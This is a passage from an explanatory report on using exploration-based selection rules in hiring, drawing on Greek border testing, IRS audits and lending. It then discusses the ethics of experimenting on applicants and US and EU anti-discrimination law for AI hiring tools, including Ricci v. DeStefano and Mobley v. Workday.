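If two in 1,000 travellers were infected, 7,000 random tests would find about 14 infected people, and the same number of tests assigned by Eva would find about 26, based on its ratio for the peak season. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer people came and Greece could test a larger share of them. An employer that interviews one applicant in 20 is closer to Greece's position in August, when it could test a smaller share and choosing well mattered most.

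The policies based on public statistics did worse partly because those statistics were poor predictors of infection among travellers. Bastani and colleagues tried to use them to predict which countries had an infection rate above 0.5% among arrivals. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, four such models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, and a model that also included a fixed adjustment for each country scored 0.62. Case counts typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days. Similarly, a firm that relied on general statistics about B's trade might learn little about its applicants from that trade.

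Besides using the estimates to choose the next day's tests, Greece used them to pick ten risky-looking countries from which travellers needed a negative test before travel. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting on Eva's early warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught in the peak season.

It is unclear how much of this came from exploration. Random testing ignores everything known about a traveller, and the other three policies use public statistics instead of Greece's own results. All four differ from Eva in more than exploration, so the 1.85 measures the value of targeting with fresh data, including exploration. The version that Nature published has the same headline figures, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021).

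The setting also suited exploration better than hiring does. A laboratory gave a clear answer within two days, infection rates changed fast enough to make old results outdated, and testing the wrong person was a minor loss. A firm waits weeks for an interview result, and longer to find out whether someone can do the job.

### Tax audits that must also measure

A tax authority audits returns to recover unpaid tax and to learn how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population. Auditing only the most suspicious returns helps it recover tax but undermines the second purpose, because it produces no results for ordinary taxpayers.

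Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on audit rules that both recover unpaid tax and help estimate the total unpaid, which was nearly half a trillion dollars. Using real audit data, they tested a method that groups tax returns by predicted underpayment and draws at random within the groups, with a higher chance for groups where more tax seems to be missing. Because the probability of each audit is known, the IRS can reweight the results to get an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. The method recovered about as much money as the rules they compared it with, including auditing the returns with the highest predictions.

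As in the replay of job applications, rules that explored did not clearly bring in more than the best-guess rule over the period studied. The IRS did gain a trustworthy estimate of what it was missing, at little cost in revenue.

### Lending to people with thin records

Exploration costs more in lending. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals, described earlier, led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

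Few lenders would approve applicants at random on a large scale, because they could lose too much money. In the earlier illustration, a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default. If a loan has a 66% chance of default, the rate among Monedo's random approvals, the lender loses $5,600 on average, whereas a firm can lose at most $1,500 on an interview. A lender can reduce its losses by making the trial loans small or by choosing only people just below its cut-off.

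Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, give a reason to pay something for such information. In US credit and mortgage data, they found that credit scores were about 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and lower-income borrowers than for others. The main cause was that many of these borrowers had short or sparse credit histories, and building the score differently would have helped little. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in approval rates and the gap in how often lenders turned down people who would have repaid or accepted people who wouldn't.

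That estimate comes from a model, since nobody has tested the effect of equalising the scores. It also doesn't specify how to equalise them. Small trial loans would add to thin credit files, but so would records of rent or utility payments, which the lender could collect without risking a default.

### The missing trial in hiring

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have used an exploration bonus to decide whom an employer interviewed. Li and colleagues found no report in industry surveys of a firm using such a rule, and their own test used archived data. Cowgill ran a live experiment, but its score included no exploration bonus.

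Newer live experiments in hiring have tested things other than whether to interview someone partly to learn from the result. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment with real applicants. They conclude that AI picks up soft skills and potential that recruiters overlook, and that recruiters' assessments suffer from several cognitive biases. These findings bear on how to score people.

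If the estimates from the replay are right, a trial of UCB against recruiters could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yields of 10% and 27%, a firm would need about 80 interviews in each group, or a little over three rounds with 50 places. Comparing UCB with the best-guess rule would take about 1,300 interviews in each group, or 52 rounds, if the true yields were 27% and 32%.

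The firm would also have to keep the groups' records separate. If the best-guess rule trained on results from the UCB group, it would benefit from exploration without spending any interviews on it, and the trial would understate the value of exploration. A short trial would also understate it, because it includes the interviews spent on learning but ends before the firm has had much chance to use what it learned.

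## Fairness to applicants and the limits set by law

When B, D and E competed for the last interview place, B got it because of a bonus of two standard deviations. D had a higher estimate than B, 0.15 against 0.12, and would have got the place under a best-guess policy. He lost a 15% chance of a job so that the firm could learn about B's trade.

### Who pays for the learning

According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the first motive for studying such rules was to design "ethical" medical trials, which produce useful data while doing as little harm to patients as possible. In a trial, the patients who get the new drug take the risk, but in hiring, the person the firm learns about gains an interview. D loses out, despite taking no part in the experiment, and will probably never hear of it.

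B may also be worse off, because although an interview takes him only a day, he may give up his current job for one that goes badly. Someone who passes the interview is also less likely to do the job well if he comes from a trade with a lower hire rate. If the interview passes 80% of the people who would do the job well and 5% of those who wouldn't, a hire rate of 0.15 in D's trade implies that 29% of its recruits would do badly, and a rate of 0.12 in B's trade implies 38%.

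A best-guess policy also disadvantages some applicants, but they are harder to see because they come from good trades whose poor early records the firm never corrects. A 2015 post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which discusses experiments in general, argues that experimenting on people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than following intuition and imposing one policy on everyone. By that reasoning, a recruiter's habitual ranking is an untested policy.

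The defence works best when the firm has no idea which candidate is better. It is weaker in D's case, because the firm thinks his chance is higher and passes him over anyway.

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how the losses from exploring are divided between groups, and points out that nobody can tell in advance how an ordinary learning rule will divide them. If the firm always takes exploratory places from the bottom of the shortlist, people like D could lose interviews so that it can learn about every other trade. It could spread the loss by drawing lots. If it needs five places and takes them from ranks 46 to 50, those five people are certain to lose their interviews. If it draws the five from ranks 31 to 50 instead, each of those 20 people has a 25% chance of losing an interview. With estimates around 0.15, this lowers each person's chance of a job by about four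 percentage points instead of 15.

Better still, the firm could pay to interview B as a 51st candidate and let D keep his place, since the firm profits from the results. The extra interview costs $1,500 and brings in $1,800 on average. Interviewers' time limits how often the firm can do this, but it could probably add a few places each round.

### Three defences against the charge of experimenting on people

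In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) judge automated experiments by three principles from research ethics: respect for persons, which protects their autonomy; beneficence, which means keeping their risk low; and justice, which they describe as "fair distribution of risk". An employer that explores can offer three defences, each addressing a different principle.

The first defence is to explore only when choosing whom to interview. This keeps the risk low, because an unsuccessful interview takes only a day of B's time, and the firm applies its usual standard before hiring him. He could still pass, leave his old job and then do badly in the new one. A lender can't use this defence, because its experiment can leave a borrower with a default on his record.

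A firm can also limit exploration to a small share of places. Fewer people then lose out, but each of them loses as much as they would in a larger programme, so the distribution of risk is still unfair unless the firm also uses the draw or the extra places.

The third defence is notice. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes gig workers whose platforms secretly ran tests that changed their ratings and how much work they got. The workers had waived their rights when they opened their accounts, and some came to see themselves as laboratory rats. A line in the terms of an application form would be no better. Even a clear notice gives D little choice, because he can opt out only by not applying.

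Bird and colleagues also ask how well the usual safeguards work when a system runs experiments on its own. A UCB rule recalculates its bonuses after every round, so the firm can't say in advance who will lose places. In medicine, an outside committee would review the plan. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI systems constantly experiment on people without such institutional checks. A firm could ask someone outside the hiring team to approve the number of exploratory places, the reason for them and the date they end.

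Consent is more useful when the firm explores by hiring someone, because the recruit bears the main risk and can refuse it. Before he resigns from his old job, the firm should tell him that it has little experience of people from his trade.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and these two prohibitions can conflict. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group defined by one of these traits. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the employer still loses if it refused an available alternative that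 met its needs with less disparate impact.

Congress added a more specific rule in 1991. The U.S. Code (2011), in *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of the same five traits. The rule doesn't mention age or disability, which other laws cover, and it doesn't apply to lending or university admissions.

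Correcting a score for a group's actual hire rate conflicts with this rule if the group is defined by race or sex. Suppose the firm hires 24% of the women and 16% of the men who score 0.20. Raising these women's scores to 0.24 would make them more accurate. But Posner (2001), in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, a federal appeals court opinion, gives a nearly identical example of forbidden "race norming", in which an employer adds ten points to every Black candidate's score because it believes that Black candidates do better at work than on tests. On that reading, the law forbids the adjustment even if it makes the scores more accurate.

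Shrinkage by group has the same problem. In the earlier example with two groups of 500, the best rule required a raw score of 1.65 from the well-measured group and 2.65 from the other. If the groups are men and women, the cut-offs differ by sex. An exploration bonus that is larger for Black applicants because the firm has interviewed few of them also changes scores by race. Li and colleagues' main model, which used race and sex to calculate the bonus, would be hard to defend for this reason. Their version without demographic data is safer, though it brought in fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

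The court cases on this ban concern written exams, so it is less certain that the ban applies to a résumé score. An employer would be unwise to rely on that doubt, because Title VII separately forbids letting race or sex be a motivating factor in an employment practice.

The firm can check whether its scores are calibrated for men and for women without changing anyone's score. If the scores are miscalibrated for either group, it can look for the cause, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, and change the model for everyone. It can base shrinkage and bonuses on trade, type of training or the number of tests a person has taken. It can also give a second test to everyone near the cut-off, whatever their race or sex.

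### The pressure from the other side

The agencies that enforce these laws adopted the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection in 1978. The official *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines explain that a process that disproportionately screens out a group is unlawful unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in some other way. The Guidelines, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), don't require a validity study when there is no such effect. Employers therefore have a strong reason to monitor outcomes by group.

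The two-group example shows how hard it is to satisfy both rules. Suppose the well-measured group is men and the poorly measured group is women. A single cut-off on the raw scores gives women 69% of the places, so men's selection rate is 45% of women's. Shrinking the scores reverses the gap, so women's rate is 45% of men's. Both results fail the four-fifths test. Adding a one-SD bonus to the shrunken scores raises the ratio to 89%, which passes, but requires different cut-offs, 1.81 for men and 2.37 for women.

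The firm also shouldn't react to every gap. If two groups of 500 applicants have identical scores and the firm fills 50 places, chance alone produces a ratio below four-fifths in about 47% of rounds. When 20 rounds are combined, the overall ratio almost never falls that low by chance. The four-fifths rule also isn't a legal definition. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) note in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* that a ratio below four-fifths often triggers a lawsuit, but that courts have also used other statistical tests.

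In the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's version of the guidelines (EEOC, 2000), evidence that justifies using a score as a pass mark may not justify ranking people by it, if ranking has a greater unequal effect. The firm also cannot make up for a biased screening step later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the Supreme Court held that the employer could not defend an exam by pointing to the "bottom line" of the whole process, because the law protects each person's chance to compete at each step.

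### Score bands in court

Score bands, which treat scores as tied when measurement error could explain the difference, seemed to let employers comply with both prohibitions. Wallace (1992), in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission*, upheld their use in San Francisco. The police department had settled race and sex discrimination claims in 1979, and its 1989 promotion exams again had an adverse impact on minority officers. The city planned to make the first 100 of 115 promotions in order of score and use bands only for the last 15.

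The band for sergeants was 4.0 points wide and included 52 of 747 candidates. The city first proposed to choose within the band by race alone, but the trial judge refused. He accepted a revised plan that also considered professional conduct, education, and training and experience. The appeals court agreed, relying on the city's admitted history of discrimination and on evidence that small differences in scores predicted performance poorly.

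The ruling didn't settle whether bands comply with the 1991 ban. The police union raised that argument only in its reply brief, and the court held that it had come too late.

Nine years later, Posner considered whether grading in bands is race norming. Chicago's fire department had graded its promotion exams this way, so that a Black candidate with 92 counted as equal to a white candidate with 93. He compared the bands to a school's letter grades, which remove meaningless distinctions and harm no group in particular. Banding is therefore not race norming in itself, but it would be if an employer adopted it "to make lower black scores seem higher".

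The purpose of a band therefore matters as much as its width. An employer is in a much better position if it sets the band from the reliability of its test, before it sees who falls where, than if it widens the band until enough minority candidates fit. Separate lists by race put an employer in an even worse position. Chicago used racially segregated promotion lists after its 1986 exam, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Biondo v. City of Chicago*. Overlawyered's *Chicago firefighters exam* (2005) reports that a jury found the city had discriminated against white firefighters, and that an appeals court upheld the finding in 2004 but cancelled the damages.

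Neither band ruling gives a private employer general permission to break ties by race. In both cases the two sides agreed that the city had discriminated in the past, and both courts treated the preference as a remedy for it. Breaking ties by lot avoids the issue. Salem and colleagues cite an appeals court that would let an employer choose at random among those who pass if it can't justify a strict ranking.

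The white firefighters in Posner's case also argued that the city should have compensated them or created extra promotions, so that taxpayers bore the cost. Posner replied that the Constitution doesn't normally settle who bears the financial cost of such a plan, and that most of the plaintiffs had suffered only a modest delay. The firm that adds a 51st interview for B voluntarily takes on the cost, as the plaintiffs wanted the court to make the city do.

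### Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) decision concerned promotion exams for New Haven's fire department. The city paid a specialist firm $100,000 to write them. The firm interviewed and rode along with serving officers, and included extra minority firefighters in its research so that the exams wouldn't unintentionally favour white candidates. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with six of 19 Black candidates (32%) and three of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). All ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. After seeing the results, the city threw them out, and 18 firefighters sued.

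The court held, by five votes to four, that this was disparate treatment because the city had rejected the results based on the race of the people who did well. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The court accepted that the gap in pass rates was large enough to start a lawsuit, but held that a statistical gap alone is far from a strong basis. The city would have needed evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less unequal results. The court also held that the city could not have reinterpreted its promotion rule to reach more candidates, since that would have broken the 1991 ban.

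So the firm shouldn't redraw a shortlist by race or sex because of a gap in one round. Evidence that the score predicts success protects the firm whichever group brings a claim. The firm should keep its calibration tables and also check job performance, because a score can predict whom the interviewers will pass and still repeat their prejudices.

Salem and colleagues argue that the ruling leaves employers more room than many of them think. New Haven's candidates had studied for months for an exam that then didn't count. Applicants don't prepare for a screening model in that way, and an employer can design the model before anyone applies. Salem and colleagues propose giving each applicant a range of scores and ranking one person above another only if their ranges don't overlap. In their example, Adam's range is 85 to 87, while Max, who is nonbinary, has a range of 80 to 90 because the model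 has seen few nonbinary candidates. The ranges overlap, so neither ranks above the other, and the employer could choose between them by lot.

The argument about timing is sound as far as it goes, since the court did not object to New Haven's efforts to make the exam fair beforehand. The wider range for Max is more doubtful. If the reason is his gender identity, the employer is treating his score differently on the basis of sex, whereas the band rulings involved bands of equal width for everyone. A range based on how many similar careers the firm has seen would avoid that problem. Salem and colleagues also cite *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* in support of group-aware screening. That 1987 ruling let an agency promote a woman who scored 73 over a man who scored 75, but it came before the ban on score adjustment.

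### The law in late 2026

Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing adverse-impact rules applied to AI selection tools. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order changes which cases agencies pursue, but disparate impact is still in the statute and rejected applicants can still sue.

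The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin let most of the challenged claims go ahead on 22 June 2026. One surviving claim is that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, so leaving a protected trait out of a model doesn't necessarily protect its supplier. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

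On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs have no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

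That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Where employers interview one applicant in 20, nearly everyone is rejected or hears nothing whether or not the score is biased, so only a comparison of interview rates could show a difference. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over didn't include it. An employer that records who was scored, and stores applicants' ages and other traits separately from the selection data, could do both analyses. The judge will hear the motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

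States and cities have added their own rules. In Connecticut, a law signed in May 2026 prevents employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. Mills reports that this part took effect on 1 October 2026 and that the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account. Employers will have fuller duties to tell applicants about the tool from October 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has discriminatory effects.

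New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Sellers cites Stanford research showing that a tool can pass an audit on its overall figures and still screen groups out. For example, a tool could select women at half the men's rate for one job and twice the men's rate for another, yet look balanced overall.

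California's Civil Rights Council has applied the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems since October 2025. Its regulations require employers to keep the related data for at least four years, which is long enough to compare early scores with later job performance. Under rules from the state's privacy regulator, businesses have until January 2027 to start notifying people before using automated technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring.

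The European Union's AI Act classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks and test their data for bias, and employers must assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. The Act also lets suppliers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools, so an employer recruiting in Europe would need to confirm which date is in force.
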